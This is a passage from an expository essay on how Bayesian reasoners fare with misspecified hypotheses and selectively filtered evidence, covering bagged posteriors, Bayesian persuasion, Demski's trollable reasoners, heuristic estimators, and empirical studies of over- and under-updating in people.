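Full-size resamples make swings rarer but don't end them. In the coin example, belief is above 99% or below 1% only about 2% of the time, but a random walk occasionally exceeds any fixed multiple of √n, so belief still enters both ranges infinitely often. Smaller resamples make belief settle, and how fast depends heavily on the resample size M. Huggins and Miller recommend M = N^0.95 by default and N^0.75 when serious misspecification is likely and data are plentiful. With N^0.75, a typical surplus leaves belief within ten percentage points of one half after about 60,000 tosses, compared with almost 10²⁴ tosses with N^0.95.

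Huggins and Miller's *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) derives the bagged posterior from Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. In this derivation, each resample represents a dataset the reasoner might have received.

Averaging lowers confidence somewhat when the list includes the true hypothesis. Suppose a coin that lands heads three times in four gives 15 heads in 20 tosses. The ordinary odds are 59,049 to 1, and averaging over resamples of 20 reduces them to about 80 to 1. The reasoner must also keep its data instead of just its latest posterior, and compute about a hundred posteriors instead of one. Several machines can share that work, but a reasoner that lacks the true hypothesis because computation is scarce might do better to use the extra computation to consider more hypotheses. The theory also assumes independent observations, and Huggins and Miller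 leave for later work its extension to series in which each observation depends on earlier ones.

### Asking how much better one hypothesis fits

Even after discounting or averaging, a posterior only compares the models under consideration with each other. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, point out that a model can get a high posterior probability merely because the alternatives are worse. They propose estimating how much better one model fits than another, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. For every observation, they record the negative logarithm of the probability each model gave it, and treat these numbers as data. The difference between two models' averages estimates how much closer one is to the truth than the other.

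With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the 3/4 hypothesis leads by 0.011 per toss, with a standard error of 0.011. A lead of one standard error is weak evidence that the 3/4 hypothesis is closer to the truth. The ordinary posterior odds from the same tosses are 10⁴⁷ to 1, because the calculation adds up the lead over all the tosses and assumes that one hypothesis is exactly right.

The method then looks for the simplest model whose fit is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Choi and colleagues prove that it finds the right set of models as data accumulate and remains stable when several fit equally well. The user chooses the tolerance, and Choi and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. To make the tolerance easier to interpret, they start with the possible improvement over a deliberately uninformative model and express the tolerance as the share of that improvement the user would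 give up for simplicity. The resulting scores are not degrees of belief in the truth of a hypothesis, so a reasoner that needs betting odds must get them another way.

### Adding hypotheses

The most direct remedy is to add the missing hypothesis. Suppose the reasoner gives a fair coin a prior of 1% and divides the rest between the two biased ones. A hundred tosses with 50 heads would raise the odds of the fair coin to about 18,000 to 1. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio of the fair coin to the 3/4 hypothesis is about 10⁶⁰⁰.

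But adding one hypothesis can create the same problem for a different coin. If the hypotheses are that the chance of heads is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, a coin with a 63.1% chance of heads is equally far from the last two, and belief moves back and forth between them forever. Allowing every possible bias removes these ties, but the tosses might depend on one another, which no choice of bias can describe.

Biologists could similarly add the tree in which all lineages split at a single point. Yang and Zhu agree that this resolves the paradox in their first simulation, but object that such a split may be biologically implausible and that the results become extremely sensitive to the prior. Another proposal is to give very short internal branches a higher prior probability when the dataset is larger. The prior then depends on how much evidence the reasoner will see, so it no longer represents a belief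 held beforehand.

A richer list of hypotheses can also keep growing without reaching the truth. Choi and colleagues took the speeds of 4,215 galaxies and asked how many overlapping bell curves best describe them. As they increased the sample from 40 galaxies to 4,000, the Bayesian posterior favored more and more curves. No fixed number fits exactly, so each increase in the data can reveal a small discrepancy that another curve would reduce. Jewson warns that even very complex models may be misspecified, and that flexibility can make a model harder to interpret and increase the computation it needs. Limited reasoners keep their lists short to avoid that extra computation.

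## Whether knowing how the evidence was selected protects the reasoner

Reasoners often leave out the hypothesis that somebody chose the evidence. *Filtered Evidence*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Every item can be true. A reasoner with unlimited computing power can largely protect itself by considering how the source decides what to show. A limited reasoner often can't work that out, and in some cases no program could.

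### Balls drawn at random and balls picked to mislead

Suppose a ball pit is either 80% red or 20% red, and a visitor thinks the two are equally likely. An attendant hands her a red ball. If he drew it at random, the likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red pit is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and her belief that the pit is mostly red rises to 80%. If he went looking for a red ball, he would have found one in either kind of pit, so the ratio is 1 and her belief should stay at 50%. A Bayesian who suspects selection should therefore update on the attendant handing her a red ball, and not only on the pit containing one, because the probability of being handed a red ball depends on how he chose it.

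Selected evidence can still be informative to someone who knows how it was selected. Suppose the attendant draws ten balls at random, hides the blue ones and hands over the two red ones. Two red balls drawn at random would multiply the odds of the mostly red pit by 16. A visitor who knows what he did can infer that the other eight were blue, so she multiplies those odds by 4²/4⁸, or 1/4,096.

Usually she won't know the rule. The table gives her belief that the pit is mostly red after an unbroken run of red balls. It depends on how probable she thought it, before the first ball, that the attendant picks only red ones:

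| Red balls in a row | No suspicion | 1% suspicion | 50% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 79.4% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 92.8% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 97.3% | 58.5% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 92.1% | 52.5% |
| 30 | above 99.9999% | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Even a slight suspicion that the attendant is choosing the balls eventually brings her back to 50%. Random draws from the mostly red pit would produce thirty red balls in a row only about once in 800 attempts, and random draws from the other pit almost never would, so she concludes that the attendant is choosing. The reasoner with the digit-printing machine had no such hypothesis, so someone could drive its belief up and down forever.

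Knowing that the balls may have been selected protects the visitor only if she has thought of the right kind of selection. A cleverer attendant would show her one blue ball for every four red ones, so that they looked like random draws from a mostly red pit. If she suspected only all-red picking, she would become almost certain that the pit was mostly red. If she instead gives a probability s to an attendant who imitates a mostly red pit whatever is really in it, and otherwise expects random draws, her odds that the pit is mostly red can never exceed 1/s. A suspicion of 1% limits them to 100 to 1.

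### Persuading a judge who knows the strategy

Economists have studied the case most favourable to the receiver, in which she knows the sender's whole strategy. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) involves a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start 30% confident that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as probable as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the full result.

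If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 60%, of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

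Her posterior is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which averages to her prior of 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging requirement is the only restriction on the sender, so some investigation can produce any set of posteriors that meets it. The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate equals Davis's limit, p/q, on the probability of a rise from 30% to 50%. The judge could defend herself by convicting only when she is at least 95% sure. By the same limit, no investigation could then get convictions in more than 31.6% of cases, barely above the 30% of defendants who are guilty.

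A receiver who knows the strategy thus has the protection that a trolled reasoner lacks. A sender could run one of Davis's processes as a series of investigations and take a judge from 50% to 95% and then down to 5%. But this would work in only about one attempt in 36, and no other series of investigations would improve those odds.

This assumes that the prior they share is correct. Suppose that 60% of defendants are guilty but the judge still starts at 30%. The same investigation then reports "guilty" in 77% of cases, and her belief in guilt averages 38.6%. A sender who knows more than the receiver can expect to move her in his favour. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies senders and receivers who start out disagreeing. In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work harder, and each increase in the bureaucrat's optimism adds less effort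 than the one before. If they share a prior, no experiment can raise the bureaucrat's effort on average, but the proof doesn't cover a politician who disagrees with him.

The prosecutor also needs the judge to trust the report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a leader who communicates through an official body, such as a central bank. The body's messages are less persuasive when it is less committed to its own report. In the courtroom, this loss of persuasiveness can be abrupt. Suppose the judge knows there is a 10% chance that the prosecutor has secretly rewritten the report to read "guilty". If he uses the investigation that would be best for him without rewriting, a guilty report now makes guilt only 46.9% probable, so she acquits everyone. He can still persuade her to convict by choosing an investigation that accuses fewer innocent people. But if the chance of rewriting is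 more than three in seven, no investigation will make her convict. This protects her completely from manipulation, but it also means she acquits every guilty defendant.

### Why predicting the troll is not enough

Unlike the judge, a reasoner about mathematics can't do all the calculations. In a follow-up to the trolling theorem, Demski asked whether such a reasoner could protect itself by learning to predict the troll.

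If the reasoner is already nearly sure of the theorem that the troll is about to prove, learning it will hardly change the odds of x. But many small changes can add up to a large one unless the reasoner's predictions improve quickly enough. Suppose that, assuming x, the reasoner gives the troll's theorems probabilities of 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. The likelihood ratios multiply to about 0.58, so belief in x falls from 50% to no less than about 37%, however long the troll continues. Now suppose the probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. After 999 theorems the ratios multiply to 1/1,000, so belief in x falls from 50% to about 0.1%, even though the reasoner gave the last theorem a probability of 99.9%.

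No reasoner of Demski's kind can improve fast enough, even against the troll that goes through the theorems of PA in a fixed order. A short, fast program could do what this troll does, yet the reasoner would fail even with far more computing power than the troll and a general method for spotting patterns in sequences. Demski says the designer could avoid this only by making the reasoner's beliefs uncomputable, letting them contradict each other, or weakening the pattern-spotting until the reasoner no longer became certain of consistent patterns.

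A reasoner fast enough to find the theorems before the troll shows them is safe, but only if it doesn't change the order of its own search to do so. If it hurries to prove whatever it expects the troll to show next, the troll is still choosing the order in which the reasoner learns the theorems, and its beliefs move just as they would have if it had waited, only sooner.

### An honest speaker and a computable listener

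Eisenstat's reasoner resists the troll because it models the source, but its model is a lottery that never changes. Demski (2020), in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argues that a richer model would conflict with other things we want from a reasoner. He imagines a listener who hears a series of claims from a speaker and updates by Bayes' rule. According to his argument, the listener cannot meet all four of these conditions:

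1. It has a rich hypothesis space. For any set of statements that a program can list, it gives some probability to the speaker listing that set.
2. It believes the speaker to be honest. If the speaker claims X, the probability of X is 1.
3. Its beliefs are minimally consistent. The probabilities of X and "not X" add up to at most 1.
4. Its beliefs are computable.

Each condition is modest on its own. The first doesn't require the listener to imagine speakers it can't keep up with, because a speaker who wants to announce a hard theorem can repeat "1 = 1" until the calculation finishes. The third requires almost no knowledge of logic.

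The argument takes the theorems of PA as the set. The listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is listing exactly those theorems, and a long enough series of matching claims could raise that probability to, say, 60%. If the hypothesis is right, the speaker will eventually claim every theorem. The listener believes whatever the speaker claims, so it must already give each theorem at least 60%, including those the speaker hasn't reached yet. By the third condition, it gives each anti-theorem at most 40%. A program that calculated each probability to within five percentage points could then separate theorems from anti-theorems, but no program can separate them.

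The listener may find it easy to predict the speaker's next claim, but its beliefs about numbers now depend on everything the speaker will ever claim. One reader asked why the listener couldn't be sure that the speaker was listing theorems but still be mistaken about which sentences were theorems. Demski answered that believing a hypothesis immediately commits a Bayesian reasoner to everything the hypothesis implies, including consequences the reasoner hasn't yet worked out.

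Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches a proof. He was unsure of the step at which confidence passes 50%, and thought the listener might have to give positive probability to the theorems arriving in one particular order. A reader replied that the first condition already guarantees this, and Demski agreed. The reply works if the listener's hypotheses are programs that each produce one fixed order. There are only countably many programs, so if every order had probability zero, the whole set would too. Suppose one order has a prior probability of one in a million. As claims arrive in that order, the prior probability of hearing all the claims so far falls towards one in a million. The listener's confidence in the order is one in a million divided by that probability, so it approaches 1.

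Other readers disagreed about which condition to blame. One pointed out that honesty, as Demski defines it, covers everything the speaker will ever say, and suggested trusting only what the speaker says within, say, the next 1,000 steps. A listener could hold this as an incomplete hypothesis, which predicts some things and leaves the rest open. Demski liked the proposal but objected that such a listener couldn't conceive of a perfectly honest speaker. Another reader thought the real difficulty was reasoning now about all the outputs of an endless process, not honesty or filtering. Demski conceded that, as research, the argument would be better framed as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn.

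That framing seems right, and it means Demski did not show that a selective speaker could drive such a listener's beliefs up and down. If his argument holds, no listener meets all four conditions, so a designer must choose which to give up. Eisenstat gives up the first. Logical inductors fail the third, since their prices can contradict each other for a time, and they don't follow Bayes' rule either.

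Demski suggests that logical inductors can nevertheless learn to handle selected evidence, using the Monty Hall problem as an example. A contestant picks door 1 of three. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door without it, in this case door 3. Someone who updates only on "the prize is not behind door 3" gives the other two doors 50% each, while someone who accounts for the host's rule gives door 2 a probability of 2/3. A logical inductor that received only that sentence would still have to learn to answer 2/3, because a trader could profit if it kept answering 50%. However, it would need to see many such games, and a troll can keep changing the game.

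He also admits that the usual Bayesian treatment still seems compelling in practice, and that he has no convincing everyday case where it fails. The closest he comes is to observe that causal models are often easy to run forward from hidden causes to visible effects but hard to run backwards. Even a reasoner with a perfect model of how an editor picks stories may be unable to work out what the editor left out.

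### True calculations chosen to mislead

The same difficulty affects programs that estimate quantities from partial calculations. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the requirements for a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. The estimator should treat two things as independent unless it is given an argument that connects them. Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes. A number x near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so they estimate that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², and adjust the figure when they notice a connection. At the time, nobody had found an estimator that met all the requirements.

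*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how easily true arguments could mislead a reasoner. The quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. Each calculation replaces one 4.5 with the real digit, and after all 20 the total is 78.

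Now suppose a source wants the estimate to be high and reveals only the digits that are 5 or more. These nine digits add up to 60. The estimator expects 4.5 for each of the other eleven, so its estimate rises to 109.5, although every calculation is correct. If the source then reveals the rest, the estimate falls to 78. If the source started with the small digits instead, the estimate would fall to 58.5 and then rise to 78. After seeing the nine large digits, an estimator that knew the source's rule would infer that the remaining ones were all between 0 and 4, expect 2 for each, and estimate 82, which is much closer to the true total.

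The 2024 paper proposes that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Its expected estimate after seeing further arguments should equal its present estimate, as the martingale property requires of a Bayesian. That wouldn't stop the source here. Before learning the sixth decimal digit of √104, the estimator rightly expects its estimate not to change on average, but the source already knows that the digit is 9.

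With finitely many digits the damage ends when the source runs out of them. With infinitely many it may never end. The 2022 paper considers totals such as

f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. If the signs behave like coin flips, the total is almost certainly finite, and typically within about 2 of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. A source that revealed only positive terms could push the estimate to 100 with about 150,000 correct calculations. It could then bring the estimate down to −100 with negative terms, and it would never run out of either.

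Christiano, Neyman and Xu show that a debate, with one side arguing for a high total and the other for a low one, may not fix this. Suppose each f(x) is instead 2 with a probability of one third and −1 otherwise, which still averages zero. Each side reveals its largest remaining term in turn. The terms revealed by the side arguing for a high total are rarer but twice as big, which gives that side a small advantage in every round. After a million rounds the estimate would be about 59, although the real total is typically within 3 of zero, and the estimate would keep rising without limit.

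Knowing that the answer lies in a fixed range doesn't help either. Suppose the estimator is estimating the first total again, but totals above 1 count as 1 and totals below −1 count as −1. Once the revealed terms add up to less than −100, the estimator assigns a very low probability to the remaining terms making up the difference, so its estimate is close to −1. The source can then reveal positive terms until the estimate is close to 1, and can keep driving it back and forth forever. Demski's trollable reasoner swings in the same way, but this estimator need not use Bayes' rule.

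Christiano, Neyman and Xu conclude that a robust estimator would need reasonable beliefs about how the arguments were selected, and would have to revise its estimate based on both the arguments and their selection. They don't say how a program could form such beliefs. The 2024 paper still lists cherry-picked arguments as an open challenge. It also finds that combining arguments is hard even when nobody is trying to mislead. For one family of problems, computing the best weights for several estimates is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem.

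### Giving little weight to arguments one cannot check

People rarely know how a skilled advocate picks his arguments, and often can't check the arguments themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander recommends that they mostly ignore such arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019), an essay first posted in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct, and he changed his mind several more times as he read further replies from each side.

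Alexander escaped by reading other cranks, who variously traced Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or waves from a meteor strike. All four theories seemed practically proven to him, yet at most one could be right. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

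He calls this the correct Bayesian response, and in odds form it is easy to see why. The evidence is that an argument sounds convincing to him, and its likelihood ratio is

P(sounds convincing | the claim is true) / P(sounds convincing | the claim is false)

Suppose a reasoner would find the case for a true theory convincing 95% of the time and the case for a false one convincing 90% of the time. Each convincing argument should then multiply the odds that the theory is true by only about 1.06. If the theory started at odds of 1 to 99, it would need about 85 independent arguments of this strength to reach even odds. An expert who was convinced by 95% of true cases but only 5% of false ones would multiply the odds by 19 each time, so two such arguments would be more than enough.

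His repeated conversions should have made him suspect that he was overestimating the strength of the evidence, because an exact Bayesian must consider repeated large swings in belief extremely improbable. If he had used likelihood ratios near 1, his belief would hardly have moved.

Alexander accepts that this policy also blocks true arguments, so someone who starts out wrong and gives every unfamiliar argument a likelihood ratio of 1 will stay wrong. He writes that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to end up as terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. He notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people who grew up in certain circles, so the policy would keep them believing in astrology. He applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

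Alexander describes a less drastic policy, followed by doctors who ignore exciting new studies until the findings have survived repeated trials and reviews. These doctors still rely on evidence, but they wait for a kind that false claims are less likely to produce, which therefore has a likelihood ratio well above 1.

However, being able to check an argument doesn't fully protect a reasoner. Demski's reasoner can verify that every line of the troll's proofs is valid, but it should still be wary, because the troll could have found a theorem of the form "x implies t" whether or not x was true. But a reasoner that was this wary of every theorem it was shown would have learned nothing about twin primes from Zhang's proof.

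## How people and language models actually move their beliefs

Alexander repeatedly changed his mind about ancient history, which suggested that he was overreacting to what he read, but he couldn't measure by how much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test that measures this for anyone who states a series of probabilities. The tester doesn't need to know what evidence the person saw or what they should have concluded from it.

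### Movement and uncertainty

The test compares how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty the person loses. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, so a step from 50% to 60% adds 0.01 and a step from 5% to 95% adds 0.81. The uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at certainty. For an exact Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

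To see why, take a single change from p to a new belief p′. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement and expanding the brackets gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The expected value of p′ is p by the martingale property, so the right-hand side is zero on average. This holds at every step, and summing over the steps gives the result.

Suppose someone is about to see two tosses of a fair coin and believes there is a 25% chance that both will be heads. Her initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is a tail, her belief drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is a head, her belief rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her expected movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty.

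Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer should therefore have an average movement of 0.25, equivalent to twenty-five steps of ten percentage points. The chance that it exceeds 5 is at most 5%, since otherwise the average would be above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin reduce that threshold to about 2.07, and their numerical results suggest that the true one is near 1.31. The reasoner with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin would exceed even the threshold of 5, because six crossings between 1% and 99% add up to a movement of at least 5.76. An onlooker could therefore have guessed that something was wrong without seeing the tosses.

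It is much harder to show from a single series that someone moves too little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and an observer gives him a 50% chance. Each uneventful day raises that figure slightly. If he wins, the observer's belief has risen from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and its total movement is close to zero. This happens half the time even to an observer who reasons perfectly. Augenblick and Rabin therefore rely mainly on averages over many series.

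The expression (2p − 1)(p − p′) is positive when belief moves back towards 50%, so excess movement means that confident people tend to become less confident. In Augenblick and Rabin's models, beliefs move too much when people overreact to new evidence or give too little weight to their prior. People who underreact to evidence move too little, as do those who give their prior too much weight, at least when that bias is strong.

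### Forecasters, a baseball program and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large collections of probabilities. A ratio of 1 is what exact Bayesians would average.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters | 291 geopolitical questions | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a baseball statistics website | 11,753 games | 0.931 |
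| Betfair, a betting exchange | 286,257 sports events | 1.046 |

The forecasters took part in a study between 2011 and 2014 whose organisers encouraged them to keep their forecasts up to date. Their beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they could explain the whole excess only if they had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Some forecasters were also more prone to excess movement than others. Those with more of it in the first half of a year tended to have more in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made an above-average number of forecasts.

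Twenty per cent is a modest excess. It does not suggest that typical forecasters were going from near-certainty to near-disbelief and back. Also, the organisers paid forecasters for taking part rather than for accuracy, so some forecasters may have put little thought into their updates.

The betting prices came much closer to the Bayesian standard. Their excess movement was 4.6%, which fell to 1.2% when Augenblick and Rabin dropped very small trades, although American football still showed an excess of 16%. The result is a hint that a market dampens the excess movement in its traders' beliefs, but a price is not one person's belief, and treating it as a probability requires extra assumptions.

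In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the test to a nationally representative survey of what people expected to earn and found a far bigger excess. The average movement was 518% of the average reduction in uncertainty, and their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess. People also revised their expectations more after wage offers higher than they had expected. A ratio this large can arise without wild swings if people revise their expectations repeatedly and end up hardly less uncertain than before.

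### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

These results seem to conflict with the laboratory experiments in which people update less than Bayes' rule requires. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a way to reconcile them in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, they found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most earlier experiments used strong evidence, but people outside the laboratory often face a steady stream of weak evidence. A forecaster who follows the news every day might therefore update too much in total, even if she would update too little after reading a decisive report.

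Large samples are a particularly important kind of strong evidence. In a 1972 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how often a fair coin would give various proportions of heads. Whether the coin was tossed 10, 100 or 1,000 times, the typical answer was about a 1 in 5 chance of between 45% and 55% heads, and about a 1 in 20 chance of between 75% and 85%. Those answers are nearly right for 10 tosses, but with 1,000 the proportion is almost sure to be between 45% and 55%, and practically certain not to exceed 75%.

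Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond (2014), in *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers*, turned this into a theory of learning. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads in a large enough sample will almost certainly be close to the coin's true rate. Their reasoner, Barney, doesn't believe this. He may know that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but he thinks each sample has its own rate, which is 60% on average but could be 50% or 75% this time. When he sees a large sample, he attributes part of the result to that sample's own rate, so he learns less about the coin than he should.

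In the main version of the model, a number ψ measures how closely Barney expects a sample to follow the true rate. An exact Bayesian corresponds to an infinite ψ, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate from experiments that people's values lie between 7 and 15. Suppose the coin lands heads either with probability θ or with probability 1 − θ, that θ is the truth and is above one half, and that Barney starts at even odds. However many tosses he sees in one sample, his odds in favour of the truth approach

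(θ / (1 − θ))^(ψ(2θ − 1))

For a 60/40 coin and a ψ of 10, the limit on his odds is 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so his confidence never gets beyond about 69%. An exact Bayesian would be that confident after seeing two more heads than tails. Over the estimated range of ψ, the ceiling for this coin is between 64% and 77%. For an 80/20 coin and a ψ of 10, the ceiling is 99.98%, because even Barney thinks it very unlikely that a coin with a 20% chance of heads would give 80% heads in a large sample.

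This bias prevents near-certainty only when the rival hypotheses make fairly similar predictions, and in those cases the prior never loses its influence. If Barney starts out more than 2.25 to 1 in favour of the wrong 60/40 coin, he will still favour it after a sample of a billion tosses.

Barney draws the correct conclusion from a single toss but underweights large samples, so his beliefs depend heavily on how the evidence is grouped. If he hears about ten heads one at a time and updates after each, his odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin rise to about 58 to 1. Suppose he then reads one report of 1,000 further tosses with 600 tails. An exact Bayesian would be practically certain that the coin favours tails. Barney treats the report as one large sample and divides his odds by only 2.2, so he remains 96% confident that it favours heads. Someone could mislead him without saying anything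 false by presenting the evidence for one side as separate stories and the evidence for the other as a single statistic. Whether people behave like this depends on how they group evidence in their minds, and Benjamin and colleagues found little research on that.

Benjamin and colleagues reviewed the experiments on inference and concluded that people typically infer too little, especially from large samples. That finding looks solid, but it is less certain that there is an absolute ceiling on people's confidence. As far as they knew, nobody had asked people about samples of more than 1,000, so the claim about endless data extrapolates from smaller samples. Some of the caution in people's answers may also reflect a reluctance to state extreme probabilities rather than actual doubt.

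### Contrary evidence read as support

Barney underestimates contrary evidence, but he always recognises which side it supports, which people don't always do. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models someone who sometimes mistakes evidence against their view for evidence in its favour.

Two hypotheses start out equally probable. Each signal a person receives points to the true one with probability θ, which is above one half. Whenever the person leans towards one hypothesis, they misread each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability q. They always read supporting signals correctly. They are unaware that they misread signals, and otherwise follow Bayes' rule exactly.

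Suppose the person currently favours the wrong hypothesis. A signal seems to support it either because the signal really does, which has probability 1 − θ, or because the signal points to the truth and the person misreads it, which has probability qθ. If the two add up to more than one half, the person's confidence in the wrong answer tends to grow as evidence comes in. This happens when

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

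If q is below this threshold, the person always abandons a wrong belief sooner or later, and ends up certain of the truth. Above it, they may become more and more certain of the wrong answer for ever. For signals that are right 75% of the time, the threshold is one in three. The chance of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis, starting from even odds, is as follows:

| Chance of misreading a contrary signal | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 75% of the time |
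|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 0% |
| 50% | 34% | 13% |
| 75% | 38% | 22% |

Most people who end up wrong were misled by their first few signals. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time, and someone misreads half of those that contradict their belief. If they get four signals ahead on the wrong side, they are 98.8% confident in the wrong answer and have only a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of ever returning to even odds. An exact Bayesian who started with the same wrong belief and saw the same kind of signals would be certain to return.

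Even an unbroken run of opposing evidence may not bring a person back to where they started. Their lead shrinks by one each time they read a signal correctly and grows by one each time they misread one. If q, the chance of misreading, is one half or less, the lead is sure to fall to zero eventually. If q is 75%, the chance that a lead of four signals ever falls to zero is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81.

When evidence is weak, even someone who rarely misreads it can get stuck on the wrong answer, because the threshold for q falls towards zero as θ approaches one half. Suppose a person starts out 60% confident in the wrong answer, receives signals that are right 55% of the time, and misreads a third of the contrary ones. They have an almost 80% chance of never giving up that answer.

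The model also implies that people who have recently changed their minds are probably less confident than they should be. While they held their old view, they misread evidence against it, so it took more evidence than they realise to change their minds. But most people have held their current view for most of the time they have been receiving evidence, so on average the bias makes people overconfident.

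There is a lot of experimental evidence that people's beliefs affect how they interpret new information, and Rabin and Schrag review much of it. In the best-known experiment, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same studies of capital punishment to 24 students who supported it and 24 who opposed it. Afterwards, the supporters said they were more in favour and the opponents said they were more against. This is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because the two groups might always have interpreted such studies differently, whatever they believed at the time.

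A 1983 experiment by John Darley and Paget Gross avoids that problem because they created the initial beliefs themselves. Students watched a film of a nine-year-old girl in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood and estimated her reading level. Those who saw only this film gave average estimates of grade 4.29 for the well-off neighbourhood and 3.90 for the poor one. Other students also watched her answer a series of questions, with mixed success. Their estimates were 4.67 and 3.71, so seeing the same answers had widened the gap from 0.39 of a grade to 0.96.

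This shows that people misread ambiguous evidence in the direction of what they already think. It doesn't show how often they do so, which matters because the model's most striking result depends on whether q is above the threshold. The model also assumes that q stays the same however much evidence arrives and however clear it is. Rabin and Schrag note that a teacher who misjudges an ambiguous essay answer is less likely to misjudge a multiple-choice test.

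### Interpreting first and remembering later

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) explains how such misreadings might arise. In the model, some signals are clear and others are ambiguous. A person uses their current belief to decide what an ambiguous signal probably means, which is reasonable if they have to act at once. Their mistake is to remember only the interpretation and later count it as a clear signal, which treats their earlier belief as new evidence.

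Suppose clear signals are right two times in three, and two people receive ten signals. Three clearly favour A, two clearly favour B, and five are ambiguous. Ambiguous signals are equally common whichever answer is true, so they should not change anyone's mind. The first person starts out 75% confident in A and the second 25% confident:

| | Start | After ten signals, ignoring the ambiguous ones | After ten signals, remembering only interpretations |
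|---|---|---|---|
| First person's belief in A | 75% | 86% | 99.5% |
| Second person's belief in A | 25% | 40% | 2% |

An exact Bayesian in either position would become a little more confident in A. But when the signals arrive in the order Fryer and colleagues use in their example, the first person counts all five ambiguous signals for A and the second counts all five for B. The order matters because it determines what each person believes when an ambiguous signal arrives. If the signals for B came first, a person who began only slightly in favour of A would switch to B and read every ambiguous signal as support for B.

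If p is the chance that a clear signal is right and π is the share of signals that are ambiguous, a person can become permanently certain of the wrong answer when

π > (p − 1/2) / p

The right-hand side equals 1 − 1/(2p), so this is Rabin and Schrag's condition with the share of ambiguous evidence in place of the chance of misreading. The substitution makes sense because an ambiguous signal hurts a mistaken person only when it would otherwise have pointed to the truth. If clear signals are right two times in three, the condition holds when more than a quarter of the evidence is ambiguous. By contrast, a finite memory with a few positions gets stuck in them for long periods but always leaves them eventually.

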